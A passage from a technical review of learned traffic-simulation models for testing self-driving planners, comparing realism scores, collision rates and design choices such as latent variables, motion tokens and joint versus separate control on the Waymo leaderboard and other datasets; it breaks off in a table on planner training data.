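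*Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) cites Cornelisse's result as a reason to treat the realism score as secondary. Its main measure is the share of generated scenes that pass checks of structure and physical plausibility. This doesn't penalize safe driving, but using a pass rate alone reintroduces the parked-car problem.

### The right statistics at the wrong moment

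A measure that ignores time can also give the same result to a car that accelerates hard at the start and one that does so at the end, even if only one of them had a reason to. In an extreme example from Cornelisse, a recording is wrongly labelled as having a brief collision early on, and a simulated car that collides at every step scores higher than one that never collides.

Separate histograms can also hide how speed depends on distance. A driver who slows down on an empty road and speeds up behind other cars can have the same distributions of speed and distance as one who does the opposite. Time to collision captures some of this relationship because it combines distance with closing speed. Cornelisse would rather measure directly how drivers yield and which gaps they accept, and treat safety as a separate requirement.

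The recording may also leave out the reason for a driver's action. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that slows down, probably for an obstruction that the recording vehicle could not see, and drops out of the recording after about 4 seconds. In simulation, SMART fine-tuned with CAT-K made the car slow down and stop in the middle of a clear road, while the paper's own method, CRAFT, kept it moving. The unexplained stop scored higher for realism (0.6120) than the sensible driving (0.5103).

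CRAFT adds a second network to a trained token model. Wang and colleagues ran the token model 32 times from each of 15,000 starting scenes and used a program to label failures such as collisions, pointless stops and driving the wrong way. The second network learned from these labels to rate each possible movement, and CRAFT makes the token model more likely to choose highly rated movements.

Wang and colleagues evaluated the model by counting abnormal events among all moving vehicles. The first two columns give shares of vehicles, and the third gives the share of scenes in which a vehicle runs a red light or stays stopped at a green one.

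| Traffic | Collided | Left the road | Traffic-light violation | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.56% | 1.59% | 20.7% | – |
| SMART | 3.13% | 2.52% | 38.8% | 0.7630 |
| SMART with CAT-K | 3.41% | 2.54% | 36.5% | 0.7647 |
| The same with CRAFT | 2.46% | 2.26% | 26.6% | 0.7189 |

By these counts, moving vehicles in the best of the three simulators still collide more than four times as often as in the recordings, a difference that is not visible in the realism score. Leaving out stationary vehicles should make the collision figures more reliable, because many false collisions come from parked cars whose labelled boxes overlap. The traffic-light figures seem less reliable, because real drivers are unlikely to break the rules in a fifth of all scenes. Some of these cases may be drivers who were slow to pull away.

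Wang and colleagues' results suggest that CRAFT has a lower realism score because its rollouts vary too little, although they attribute it to the score rewarding similarity to incomplete recordings. Before CRAFT, the average rollout was 3.88 m from the recorded paths and the best of 32 was 1.99 m away. With CRAFT, the figures were 3.55 m and 3.34 m. Since the best rollout is hardly better than the average, the 32 must be nearly alike, and a likelihood score should penalise that. The abnormal-event rates are also biased towards CRAFT, because its second network learned to avoid many of the events they count.

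### One future, and an ego vehicle that behaves itself

Each scene has only one recorded future, so a simulated driver who sensibly turns left gets no credit if the real one went straight. This matters less over tens of thousands of scenes, because a model that offers several plausible futures will more often include the recorded one. Montali and colleagues found that a forecasting network scored 11% higher when it produced 32 different rollouts than when it repeated its most likely rollout 32 times.

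The score is also a poor measure of how the traffic would respond to a planner that brakes for no reason or pushes into a queue, which is what a simulator is meant to show. More data cannot fix this, because entrants choose the model that drives the ego vehicle and have every reason to make it imitate the recorded driver. Montali and colleagues suggest testing entries with planners that the entrants do not control, but entrants would then have to submit software instead of paths.

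In some 2023 results, traffic that reacted less often scored higher. One forecasting network scored 0.575 when it replanned twice a second and 0.338 when it replanned ten times a second. It was trained in open loop, so its errors probably built up faster when it used its own output more often. An entry that replanned only once every two seconds scored 0.608 and finished behind only one other team, although it did not fully meet the rules. The organisers checked compliance by reading each team's report.

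### Small gaps near the top

Pei and colleagues compare eight models on the 2025 test, with scores from 0.7814 to 0.7858. The standard error on a similar number of scenes is about 0.0003, so the 0.0044 gap between the highest and lowest scores is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 0.0006 gap between first and second place could be. To compare models from different years, Ahmadi and colleagues gave every model a perfect result for red lights, which adds about 0.001 to each of these scores, more than the gap between first and second place.

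A small difference in total score may also be a poor guide to how different the traffic looks, so a tester can learn more from the ten separate results. The self-play cars of Cornelisse and colleagues, which learned without human data and drove much faster than people, scored only 0.22 for the motion group, but that group carries just a fifth of the weight and their total was still 0.68. SUMO, a long-established simulator whose cars follow written rules, scored a similar 0.653 on the 2024 version in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

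### Beyond eight seconds

Eight seconds is enough for a lane change, but a planner may need several minutes to cross a town. Faults become more common as a rollout goes on. In 20-second tests on nuScenes by Xu and colleagues, one-level models left the road increasingly often, while BITS remained fairly stable. Wang and colleagues also saw abnormal behaviour become more frequent during rollouts of SMART with CAT-K. CRAFT had reduced this abnormal behaviour by 24% after 9 seconds.

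In longer rollouts, the ego vehicle also leaves behind many of the cars it started with. At 10 m/s, it covers 80 m in 8 seconds and 300 m in 30. If no new cars appear, it ends up on empty streets, with no other traffic to collide with. InfGen, the model in *Long-term Traffic Simulation with Interleaved Autoregressive Motion and Scenario Generation* (2025), is designed for 30-second simulations and alternates between moving existing road users and generating new ones.

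Testers cannot use Waymo's score to evaluate such a 30-second rollout. The original recordings last only 20 seconds, so there is no recorded traffic to compare with the final 10, and testers must rely on failure rates and general traffic statistics. Montali and colleagues planned to add measures of how many vehicles appear or disappear at each moment and how far they are from the ego vehicle, but the 2025 rules still exclude all road users who arrive after the start.

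## Joint or separate control of the simulated drivers

TrafficSim samples one joint plan for all the drivers in the scene, which keeps their choices compatible. BITS controls each car separately, so an outside planner or any other program can drive one of them. The difference matters most at the crossing described earlier, where one car arrives from the west and another from the south, and each goes first in half of the recordings.

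If the two cars choose independently, half of the scenes end in a clash or a standoff. This assumes that each car decides only once. Suppose instead that the cars look again every half second, and that each waiting car sets off with probability $p$. Any standoff eventually ends, and the chance that both cars set off in the same step is

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + 2p(1-p)} = \frac{p}{2-p}.$$

This is 33% for $p = 0.5$ and 5% for $p = 0.1$, but with $p = 0.1$ it takes 2.6 seconds on average before either car moves. Setting off together doesn't have to cause a crash, because half a second later each car can see the other moving and brake. Whether it brakes depends on how well the model has learned to react.

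With a shared sample, a single draw decides which car goes first, so neither problem arises as long as the draw controls both cars. Suppose instead that the southern car is the ego vehicle, and its planner has no access to the draw. If the draw sends the western car first half the time and the planner goes half the time, both cars go in a quarter of the scenes, as with independent drivers. Joint sampling still coordinates the simulated drivers with each other, but a tester cares most about their encounters with the ego vehicle.

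### What Waymo's rule forbids

Waymo's competition requires every entry to separate the ego vehicle from the rest of the traffic, so that testers can swap planners. Over a whole rollout of $T$ steps, the one-step formula given earlier becomes

$$p(S^{\text{ego}}_{1:T}, S^{\text{others}}_{1:T} \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(S^{\text{ego}}_t \mid S_{<t}, c)\; q(S^{\text{others}}_t \mid S_{<t}, c),$$

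where $c$ is the map and the recorded start, and $S_{<t}$ is everyone's position before step $t$.

The rule forbids the ego vehicle and the traffic from sharing a random draw. It allows joint control of all the other agents, because Waymo lets entrants split $q$ into separate drivers but doesn't require it.

Two of the 2023 entries that Montali and colleagues describe broke the rule. Joint-MultiPath++ produced all 32 rollouts of the whole scene in one pass. MTR+++ forecast six paths for each road user and searched for a combination without collisions, but didn't separate the ego vehicle from the others. A third entry, CAD, did separate them, but it resampled the whole future whenever it contained a crash, which can hide a planner's mistakes. If a planner pulls out in front of traffic and gets hit in 8 of 32 rollouts, resampling those 8 until none contains a crash makes the planner look safe.

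The rule is also hard to enforce. Even if entrants submitted software instead of finished paths, a program that keeps any memory between steps could store a complete plan in it.

### Shared latents and separate drivers

TrafficBots gives each driver a private destination and personality, which the network adds only after the drivers have exchanged information about their positions and motion. Zhang and colleagues also tried TrafficSim's arrangement, where each driver's latent is available to all the others. The table compares the two versions. A "miss" is a road user whose simulated path strays too far from the recorded one.

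| Measure | Private latents | Shared latents |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, with the recorded future | 42% | 22% |
| Misses, without it (best of six) | 39% | 41% |
| Vehicle collisions, with the recorded future | 11.5% | 12.8% |

Sharing almost halves the misses when the latents come from the recorded future. It doesn't help when the model has only the past, and collisions rise slightly, so the improvement may be partly memorisation. Zhang and colleagues reject the shared version because it needs every driver's destination and personality before the rollout starts, and an outside planner has neither. A simulator could invent a latent for the ego vehicle, but the other drivers would then respond to intentions that the planner doesn't have. STRIVE avoids this by running the planner first and fitting a latent to its path, which is possible in a search that repeats the scene 200 times but not in a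 single live test.

Xu and colleagues argue for separate control in BITS because a practical simulation mixes different kinds of drivers, some following rules and others using learned models. A driver that needs no coordination with the rest can join any such mixture. They concede that the possible combinations of independent choices multiply as cars are added. If ten cars each have two reasonable manoeuvres, there are 1,024 combinations, many of which never occurred in the recordings. BITS relies on its neighbour predictions and its filter to handle these combinations.

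### Latents that contain other people's decisions

Private latents can still carry information about other road users. The encoder can store a reaction as if it were the driver's own intention, as with the car that brakes for the one ahead in TrafficSim's training.

Suppose that in half of the recordings the ego vehicle merges in front of a certain car, which brakes, and in the other half it stays in its lane and the car keeps its speed. The encoder can store "brake" or "keep speed" in the car's latent, and the decoder can then reproduce the car's behavior from the latent without using the ego vehicle's motion. This reconstructs every recording perfectly. In simulation, however, the model draws the latent before the planner chooses whether to merge. In a quarter of the scenes the ego vehicle merges and the car doesn't brake, and in another quarter the car brakes although the ego vehicle stays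 in its lane. These are the same proportions as at the crossing, because the car now acts independently of the ego vehicle.

*Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments* proves a general version of this for a single decision. Let $S$ be the outside event, $A$ the recorded action, $\hat A$ the simulated action and $\hat G$ the latent inferred from the recording. Assume that reconstruction is perfect and that the model depends on the latent as much in simulation as it did in training. Then

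$$H(A \mid \hat G) < I(S; A) \quad\Rightarrow\quad I(S; \hat A) < I(S; A).$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the latent is known, and $I$ is the information two quantities share. In the merging example, the event determines the action, so $I(S;A)$ is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The latent also determines the action, so $H(A \mid \hat G)$ is zero and the condition holds. The simulated action then shares no information with the event. This loss of information may be smaller in a rollout of many steps, because the driver has more chances to see the merge and respond.

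Drawing the latent from the recorded future causes a different failure. TrafficBots does this when it re-creates a recorded scene for a new planner. If the recorded ego vehicle merged at second 3, the latent can carry that information, and the car behind may then brake at second 3 whatever the new planner does. If the planner merges at second 1, that car may brake two seconds too late.

The paper also applies its argument to TrafficSim. During training, the latents of different drivers fit together because they all come from one recording, but in simulation Suo and colleagues draw them independently. The decoder may therefore receive combinations that never occurred in training, such as two drivers whose latents each encode that the other will yield. The paper suggests that TrafficSim's collision penalty may help partly by correcting this. That is plausible, since the penalty applies to plans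 drawn from the prior, but the penalty lowered the collision rate only slightly.

The paper's remedy, Robust Type Conditioning, trains the driver partly on latents from the prior, which the driver cannot distinguish from latents that came from the recording. If it relies on a latent indicating that a gap will open, it will sometimes drive into a gap that stays closed, and the network that scores realism will penalise it. The driver therefore learns to take outside events from the scene and only its own preferences from the latent. On the Waymo data, this method had a collision rate of 4.2%, compared with 5.4% for a similar model without latents, and it matched the recorded distribution of distances travelled more closely. Using a route along the lanes as the latent also prevents the leak, because a route contains no timing. But a route can't represent driving style, and the route-based model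 in the same test collided in 6.4% of segments.

### Taking the ego vehicle away from the model

In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) measured how well a traffic model performs when it no longer controls one of the cars. They simulated 4,393 Waymo scenes twice, first with the model controlling every road user and then with the ego vehicle replaying its recorded path. A good model should do about as well the second time, because the replayed car drives exactly as a person did.

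In one scene, TrafficBots V1.5 drove the ego vehicle through a junction without slowing, with another car behind it. In the recording, the ego vehicle had stopped for a yellow light. When it stopped in the second simulation as well, the car behind failed to react and ran into it. A planner trained in such traffic would learn that stopping at junctions is dangerous.

Schofield and colleagues count a scene as confused if removing the ego vehicle lowers the realism score by more than 0.05, either for the whole scene or for the other road users alone.

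| Model | Realism score | Confused scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| TrafficBots V1.5 with control dropout | 0.655 | 7.2% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP, another generative traffic model, has a better realism score than TrafficBots but more than twice as many confused scenes. Including the road users who directly affect the ego vehicle's driving raised TrafficBots' rate of confused scenes from 16.7% to 24.8%. Waymo's score leaves out some of these road users, even though they are the ones testers most need simulated accurately.

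Schofield and colleagues attribute the confusion to training in which the model controls every road user. Each simulated driver then interacts only with copies of itself and gets used to their cooperation. Their remedy, control dropout, gives each road user a 10% chance of replaying its recorded path during training. This more than halved the confusion with little loss of realism. The leaking latents described above could also contribute to the failures of TrafficBots, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

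SMART's result is encouraging but covers an easy case, because replaying the ego vehicle's recorded motion keeps the traffic in situations like those SMART learned from. A planner that brakes oddly or squeezes into gaps would be a harder test. Schofield and colleagues also used the original SMART. Fine-tuning with CAT-K or reinforcement learning lets the model drive the traffic during training, which might bring some of the confusion back.

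### How token models take turns

SMART avoids most of the conflict between joint and separate control because it commits each road user to only half a second of movement at a time. A planner can supply the ego vehicle's movement in place of SMART's token, and the other drivers will see the result at the next step. SMART has no latent variable to fill with the recorded future. The drivers coordinate by reacting to one another every half second.

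Independent draws can still clash within a step. Philion, Peng and Fidler (2023), in *Trajeglish*, remove this weakness by letting the drivers choose in order, so that each one sees the movements already chosen in the same step. If the planner goes first, one step has the probability

$$p(s_t^{\text{ego}} \mid \text{past}) \times p(s_t^{\text{others}} \mid \text{past}, s_t^{\text{ego}}).$$

At the crossing, the second car to choose could take into account that the first had just set off. Waymo's rule is stricter because the other vehicles must choose without information about the ego vehicle's current move.

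Real drivers don't take turns in this way, but recordings can make it look as if they do. Philion and colleagues point out that people react between recorded moments and that the data leave out eye contact and indicators. Two drivers may also have settled who goes first before the recording began. In their tests, knowing the others' current choices always improved the prediction of a driver's next move, but it helped much less when the model had more than four steps of history. Waymo's competition provides eleven recorded positions, so sampling the movements separately should usually lose little there. Choosing in order did reduce vehicle collisions in every setting they tried, most clearly when the model started from a single moment.

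The same work shows why replayed traffic is a poor test of a simulated driver. When Philion and colleagues had their model drive one car and replayed the rest, that car's path was closer to the recorded one than when the model drove every car. This is because the replayed cars' movements reveal what the real driver did. For example, if a car slows to let someone in, the model can infer the real driver's next move from the gap. The Waymo test of Robust Type Conditioning also replayed the road users that the model did not control, so the same effect may have improved its results.

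Checking every combination of tokens to coordinate a whole scene is infeasible, because 5 candidate movements for each of 10 drivers give nearly 10 million combinations at every step. CRAFT, which rates movements before the cars make them, instead samples a few complete scenes and rates each driver against what the others do in them. Wang and colleagues argue that this is good enough because cars can't change their motion much in half a second.

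### Reacting to a plan that nobody has carried out

A simulator can observe the scene afresh at every step and still leak information about future actions if its simulated drivers have access to each other's plans. *CaFe* (Tung, Phoolari and colleagues, 2026) studies simulators that take instructions in plain language. If a tester tells one car to cut in late, the car behind should brake only once it sees the cut-in begin. In many designs, it slows down beforehand, which opens a gap and spoils the test.

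Their requirement is that a driver's next movement $x_i$ may depend on the visible scene, on random numbers $\xi$ and on the driver's own instruction $C_i$, but not on the instructions of the other drivers. With $N$ drivers, this means

$$p(x_i \mid \text{scene}, \xi, C_1, \dots, C_N) = p(x_i \mid \text{scene}, \xi, C_i).$$

Simulated drivers may share random numbers, so two cars can still use a common draw to settle which goes first. They may also anticipate another car's next move, for example when it drifts towards the lane marking.

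To detect leaks, Tung and colleagues run a scene with instructions, then run it again without them. In the second run, the instructed cars repeat their movements from the first, and the random numbers stay the same. Nothing visible changes between the runs, so any difference in the other drivers' movements must come from a leak. The table gives the share of nearby moving drivers who, after 8 seconds, were more than half a metre from where they were at that time in the first run.

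| What a driver can read | Displaced drivers | Collisions | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's instructions | 82.7% | 6.06% | 0.7651 |
| Everyone's unexecuted plans | 26.7% | 5.82% | 0.7628 |
| Past motion only | 0% | 10.42% | 0.7475 |
| Past motion and public predictions (CaFe) | 0% | 4.81% | 0.7631 |

The design that leaks most has the highest realism score, so Waymo's measure does not detect the problem. Removing all access to the others' futures stops the leak but nearly doubles the collisions, because drivers need some idea of what the others will do. CaFe provides this by running the model twice at each step. The first run gets no instructions and predicts everyone's movement from their visible motion. The second plans each driver's real movement, using only those predictions for everyone else.

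The 26.7% figure overstates how often a driver visibly reacts too early, because small differences grow over 8 seconds. When all the cars drove freely, the car behind changed its motion before the instructed car in only 2.6% of rollouts.

An outside planner raises the same difficulty as a secret instruction, because its next move exists only in its own software. If a model invents a plan for the ego vehicle and shares it with the other drivers, they will respond to something the planner may never do. CaFe's public predictions are also guesses about the ego vehicle, but they are based on its visible motion and change when it does something unexpected. Tung and colleagues simulated every road user themselves, so CaFe has not yet been tested with an outside planner.

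## The families compared on the same tests

Few of the results so far can be compared directly. TrafficSim's results come from private recordings, and the tests of the other models differed in their scenes, rollout lengths and definitions of a collision. Researchers can address this either by rebuilding rival models and running everything on one dataset, as the BITS and TrafficBots papers did, or by all submitting to the same leaderboard.

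### BITS against rebuilt rivals

Xu and colleagues trained every model for 100,000 steps with the same bird's-eye images and the same type of image network, then ran each in the 20-second tests described earlier. Besides SimNet and TrafficSim, they rebuilt Trajectron++, a forecasting CVAE with a discrete latent variable. The likelihood columns show their learned measure of realism.

| Model | Failures, Lyft | Failures, nuScenes | Diversity, Lyft | Diversity, nuScenes | Likelihood, Lyft | Likelihood, nuScenes |
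|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNet | 38.35% | 24.58% | 0 | 0 | 0.112 | 0.167 |
| TrafficSim, rebuilt | 26.98% | 27.08% | 7.68 | 4.28 | 0.126 | 0.176 |
| The same with BITS's filter | 22.97% | 25.97% | 7.96 | 4.43 | – | – |
| Trajectron++ | 15.62% | 49.76% | 3.23 | 7.06 | 0.135 | 0.155 |
| The same with BITS's filter | 16.03% | 9.84% | 2.75 | 7.73 | – | – |
| BITS without its filter | 25.37% | 14.72% | 16.84 | 6.36 | – | – |
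| BITS | 9.97% | 6.63% | 22.94 | 8.40 | 0.131 | 0.276 |
| Recorded traffic | 18.36% | 11.99% | 0 | 0 | 0.142 | 0.275 |

BITS fails least on both datasets, but without its filter it is barely ahead of TrafficSim on Lyft. When both models use the filter, which is the fairest comparison of their learned parts, BITS keeps a large lead. TrafficSim's samples seem to give the filter few useful choices. Trajectron++ with the filter comes close to BITS on nuScenes, so a goal map is not the only way to provide useful choices.

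The model labelled TrafficSim lacks much of what made the original effective. Xu and colleagues ran an independent copy for each car and dropped the collision penalty, because they did not assume control over everyone in the scene. They also don't mention training the model on its own rollouts, which reduced collisions more than anything else in Suo and colleagues' experiments. The TrafficSim results in the table therefore measure the performance of a Gaussian latent attached to BITS's image network, and provide little evidence about joint sampling. The SimNet in the table also has a smaller image network than the one its designers used.

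The share of cars that leave the road for more than a second is a more reliable measure than the failure rate, which imprecise bounding boxes inflate. Only 1.22% of recorded cars left the road on Lyft and 0.64% on nuScenes. On nuScenes, the rate was 1.20% for unfiltered BITS, 11.16% for TrafficSim and 11.95% for SimNet. On Lyft, the rates were 3.94%, 13.53% and 3.61%, in the same order. The two-level design of BITS kept cars on the road much better than SimNet on nuScenes, where training data were scarce, but no better on Lyft, where they were plentiful. This gives some support to the claim that BITS needs less data.

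Despite the near-tie on Lyft, TrafficSim's cars left the road more often than unfiltered BITS's, and fewer of them collided (15.98% against 22.37%).

BITS did worse than other models on some measures. On Lyft, its distribution of speeds was further from the recordings than any other model's in the table. On nuScenes, its speeds matched the recordings about as well as SimNet's, but its jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) matched less well than that of either latent-variable model. The results have no error bars, so small differences may be due to chance.

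### TrafficBots with its rivals' parts

Zhang and colleagues kept their own network and the Waymo data, and swapped in design choices from SimNet and TrafficSim. This copies each model less faithfully but makes the effect of a single choice clearer. For SimNet, they tested changing the training method, removing the latents, and doing both.

In the next table, "latents" means the personality and the destination. The error is for the best of six predictions made from the past alone. The overlap rate comes from the same test and measures how often predicted paths run into other road users. The collision rate comes from one rollout that also uses the recorded future.

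| Training | Latents | Error | Overlap rate | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own rollouts | yes | 1.49 m | 0.15 | 11.5% |
| Own rollouts | no | 1.91 m | 0.15 | 13.6% |
| Behaviour cloning | yes | 3.11 m | 0.21 | 33.4% |
| Behaviour cloning | no | 2.76 m | 0.21 | 21.9% |

In this comparison, the training method affects the error more than the latents do. Training on rollouts instead of behaviour cloning cuts the error by 31% without latents and by 52% with them. Adding latents cuts the error by 22% when the model trains on rollouts, but raises it by 13% when the model trains only by behaviour cloning.

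Even the 22% overstates the benefit of the latents. Without them the model has no randomness, so its six attempts are identical and it effectively gets one try. The collision column also favours the latents, because the personality there comes from the recorded future. The overlap rate is less directly affected by either advantage, and it is the same with and without latents. The latents seem to have added variety and brought the simulation closer to the recording, with no clear gain in safety.

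Zhang and colleagues do not explain why latents hurt a model trained by behaviour cloning. One possibility is that cloning restarts every prediction from a recorded position, so the model never has to learn how to drive with a fixed personality through a whole rollout. The researchers also stopped training every version after 48 hours, although the full model needed almost a week to converge, so behaviour cloning might have caught up a little with more time.

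For TrafficSim they tried three changes, one at a time:

- Redrawing the personality at every step raised the error without the recorded future from 1.49 m to 1.81 m. But a TrafficBots step lasts a tenth of a second, so this version redraws five times as often as TrafficSim does.
- Sharing the latents among all drivers left that error almost unchanged, at 1.52 m.
- Removing the formula that turns accelerations and turning rates into positions raised collisions to 48.0%. The cars were in roughly the right places, but their headings were wrong by 55 degrees on average, compared with 3 degrees for the full model.

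The last change may not represent TrafficSim. Xu and colleagues included a vehicle-motion formula in their rebuilt TrafficSim and credited the original paper for it, while Zhang and colleagues list the absence of one as a TrafficSim trait. The two teams rebuilt the model differently and neither included its collision penalty, so Suo and colleagues' own results remain the best evidence about the complete design.

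### One leaderboard, several versions of the score

Teams submit their own rollouts to Waymo's leaderboard, so they don't have to rebuild each other's models to compare them. However, Waymo keeps results from older versions of the score on separate pages, and papers sometimes mix them. For example, Lu and colleagues list CNeVA's 2025 score of 0.7145 above TrafficBots V1.5's 2024 score of 0.6988.

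Ahmadi and colleagues recalculated older entries using the 2025 weights and giving every model a perfect red-light result. The table lists these scores separately from the official ones, which come from Pei and colleagues and, for CNeVA, from Lu and colleagues. UniMM is a mixture model, which assigns a probability to each of several candidate movements and draws one. TrajTok is a token model that uses hand-written rules to help build its vocabulary.

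| Model | Family | Parameters | Official 2025 score | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNeVA | latent style with a flow model | – | 0.7145 | – |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | variational | – | – | 0.7167 |
| Versatile Behavior Diffusion | diffusion | – | – | 0.7375 |
| UniMM | mixture | 4 million | 0.7829 | 0.7839 |
| SMART, retrained | token | 7 million | 0.7814 | 0.7824 |
| SMART with CAT-K | token | 7 million | 0.7846 | 0.7856 |
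| TrajTok | token | 10 million | 0.7852 | 0.7861 |
| SMART-R1 | token, with reinforcement learning | 7 million | 0.7858 | – |

The perfect red-light result adds about 0.001 to the score. Allowing for that, TrafficBots V1.5 and CNeVA are level, although Lu and colleagues' table ranks one above the other. The correction could be larger for TrafficBots V1.5 if its cars run more red lights than those of the token models. RLFTSim, the other SMART model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, has a recalculated score of 0.7867. Subtracting 0.001 puts it level with SMART-R1, so there is no clear leader.

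The gap between token models and the two latent-variable models is much larger, at about 0.066, and the two latent-variable models lose points on different measures. For TrafficBots V1.5, two-thirds of the gap to retrained SMART comes from the interaction measures, such as collisions and distances between road users. CNeVA nearly matches SMART on motion (0.473 against 0.485), and almost all of its gap comes from interactions and staying on the road.

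Lu and colleagues blame errors that build up during the rollout because CNeVA trains only on recorded situations. In their own tests, its simulated road users were off the road 1.3 to 1.9 times as often as recorded ones by the end of 8 seconds. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a version of CNeVA on its own rollouts. SMART also starts from behaviour cloning but has much less of this problem, so something else in the design must matter too.

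The diffusion model scores between the two groups. It trails SMART most on the map measures, followed by motion, and it handles interactions better than TrafficBots V1.5.

### SUMO, with fewer than 100 settings

SUMO's written rules cover following other vehicles, changing lanes and crossing junctions. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2026) converts Waymo's scenes into SUMO's road networks and compares SUMO with learned models on the 2024 version of the score. These figures are not comparable with those in the previous table.

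| Model | Realism | Motion | Interaction | Map | Error, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.751 | 0.445 | 0.805 | 0.857 | 1.54 m |
| Versatile Behavior Diffusion | 0.720 | 0.417 | 0.782 | 0.814 | 1.47 m |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.699 | 0.430 | 0.711 | 0.836 | 1.88 m |
| SUMO | 0.653 | 0.329 | 0.715 | 0.759 | 5.83 m |

SUMO matches TrafficBots V1.5 on interactions without any training. Its variety comes partly from random settings for each driver, such as reaction time and willingness to change lanes. The rest comes from the routes, which a search program picks with a preference for main roads. Many of these routes will differ from the ones the real drivers took, which probably explains part of the 5.83 m error.

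SUMO's cars follow lanes but get a low map score because the score measures agreement with the recording. SUMO's lanes have a fixed width, so the edges of its roads often don't line up with the real ones. SUMO also has no driveways or car parks, so a program has to hold parked cars still. Vehicles that don't fit on the road network either stay put or continue at a constant speed and turning rate.

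The paper points out that SUMO reaches 86.9% of the best learned model's score with about 0.001% of its parameters. That percentage overstates how close SUMO comes, because even cars that simply keep their speed and heading score 0.40 in Lu and colleagues' comparison, while the recorded paths score 0.83. SUMO covers about 59% of the distance between those two scores, and SMART about 81%. These two estimates are rough because the comparison mixes versions of the score.

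SUMO does better in 60-second rollouts. Its off-road rate was 0.73%, compared with 2.06% for SMART and 15.26% for TrafficBots V1.5. Its collision rate was 0.47%, compared with 0.35% for SMART and 25.07% for TrafficBots V1.5. The paper concludes that SUMO is more stable than the learned models, but SUMO beat SMART only at staying on the road.

SMART has a low collision rate but can still make serious mistakes. In one scene, simulated cars turning left failed to yield to oncoming traffic 50 seconds into the rollout, and several collided.

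comBOT combines the two kinds of model in an ensemble of a fine-tuned SMART and a cognitive model of driving. It scored 0.7837 on the official 2025 test, slightly below the 0.7846 for SMART with CAT-K alone. The combination therefore did not improve realism on this test, though its effect on longer rollouts may differ.

### Latents, training, data and scale

It is tempting to read the leaderboard as a defeat for latent variables, but a mixture model has one too. With $K$ candidate movements, it assigns the next movement $y$ the probability

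$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\, p_k(y \mid x),$$

where the choice of candidate $k$ is a discrete latent with probabilities $\pi_k$. Because $K$ is finite, the model can compute this sum exactly.

Suppose "straight on" has probability 0.7 and "right" has 0.3, and the recorded movement has a density of 0.02 under "straight on" and 1.5 under "right". The total is 0.014 + 0.45 = 0.464, of which "right" supplies 97%. Training can therefore credit the right-turn candidate without an encoder that takes the future as input. A CVAE with a continuous latent cannot sum over a short list of candidates in this way, so it needs an encoder and risks memorisation.

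UniMM and retrained SMART score almost the same, so a model doesn't need a fixed vocabulary of tokens to score high. A model with a lasting latent can also score high, as NIVA does with 0.7543, well above TrafficBots V1.5 on either version of the score. NIVA's intention is discrete and its style is continuous, but it differs from TrafficBots in too many other ways to tell which choice helped.

Among token models, training affects scores more than the remaining differences in design do. In Ahmadi and colleagues' recalculation, the original SMART entry scores 0.7755 and their retrained version of the same model scores 0.7824. That difference of 0.0069 is larger than the 0.0044 gap between the best and worst of the eight models that Pei and colleagues compare.

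Model size explains little of the difference in performance in this range. Of the eight models, those with known parameter counts have between 4 and 10 million, and the smallest outperforms two that are nearly twice as large. Making SMART much larger had also improved its results only slightly.

Data had a much larger effect in the BITS experiments. On Lyft, which has about 1,000 hours of driving, Trajectron++ had the fewest failures of any unfiltered model. On nuScenes, which has 5.5 hours, it had the most failures of the unfiltered models in the table, so a model's ranking on one dataset may not hold on another. This matters less on Waymo's leaderboard, where entrants mostly train on the same recordings.

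A ranking by realism can also differ from a ranking by safety, as the self-play results of Cornelisse and colleagues showed. The table lists the best evidence for each family, judged by that family's own criteria.

| Family | Source of variety | Training | Known weakness | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules (SUMO) | random driver settings and routes | none | unnatural motion, tied to lanes | lowest off-road rate over 60 seconds |
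| One-step cloning (SimNet) | none | recorded situations | growing errors, a single future | avoids a stationary car in 97% of scenes |
| Joint latents (TrafficSim) | a new draw for the scene every half second | own rollouts and a collision penalty | awkward with an outside planner | 0.50% collisions, on private data |
| Lasting style (TrafficBots, CNeVA) | one style per driver | own rollouts (TrafficBots) or recorded situations (CNeVA) | latents can memorise; more collisions than token models | measured response to requested speed in CNeVA |
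| Goal, then driving (BITS) | sampled goals | recorded situations | relies on a hand-written filter | fewest failures on Lyft and nuScenes |
| Diffusion | random noise | removing noise from recorded paths | heavy computation, weaker road-keeping | follows a user's rules closely in CTG |
| Mixture (UniMM) | a draw among candidate movements | recorded driving | few tests outside Waymo's score | 0.7829 on the 2025 test with 4 million parameters |
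| Motion tokens (SMART) | a draw per driver every half second | cloning, then fine-tuning | rare manoeuvres seldom appear | 0.7858 on the 2025 test for SMART-R1 |
| Self-play with human data | random choice of actions | trial and reward, with a human guide | less human-like motion | 0.2% collisions when one model drives everyone |

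## Simulated traffic as training data for planners

A learned traffic model contains no information about human driving beyond what comes from its recordings and what its designers built in, such as a collision penalty. A planner might still learn more from the model's output than from the recordings. Generated traffic can add variety, for example by transferring a manoeuvre recorded on one street to another. It can train the planner to recover after its car is put slightly off course, which recorded drivers seldom had to do. It can also show the consequences of the planner's own choices, whereas a recording of a driver who waited for a gap doesn't show what would have happened if that driver had pushed in.

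### Generated snippets in place of recordings

In 2021, Suo and colleagues tested TrafficSim as a source of training data. They generated about 15,000 five-second snippets, starting from scenes in the simulator's own training set, and trained a simple planner to imitate every driver in them. The planner took the map and everyone's recent positions and predicted ten positions covering the next 5 seconds. They also trained the same planner on an equal amount of recorded driving and on data from the six rival simulators, and tested every version on real scenes.

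| Training data | Collisions | Planning error | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 10.56% | 4.85 m | 31.05 m |
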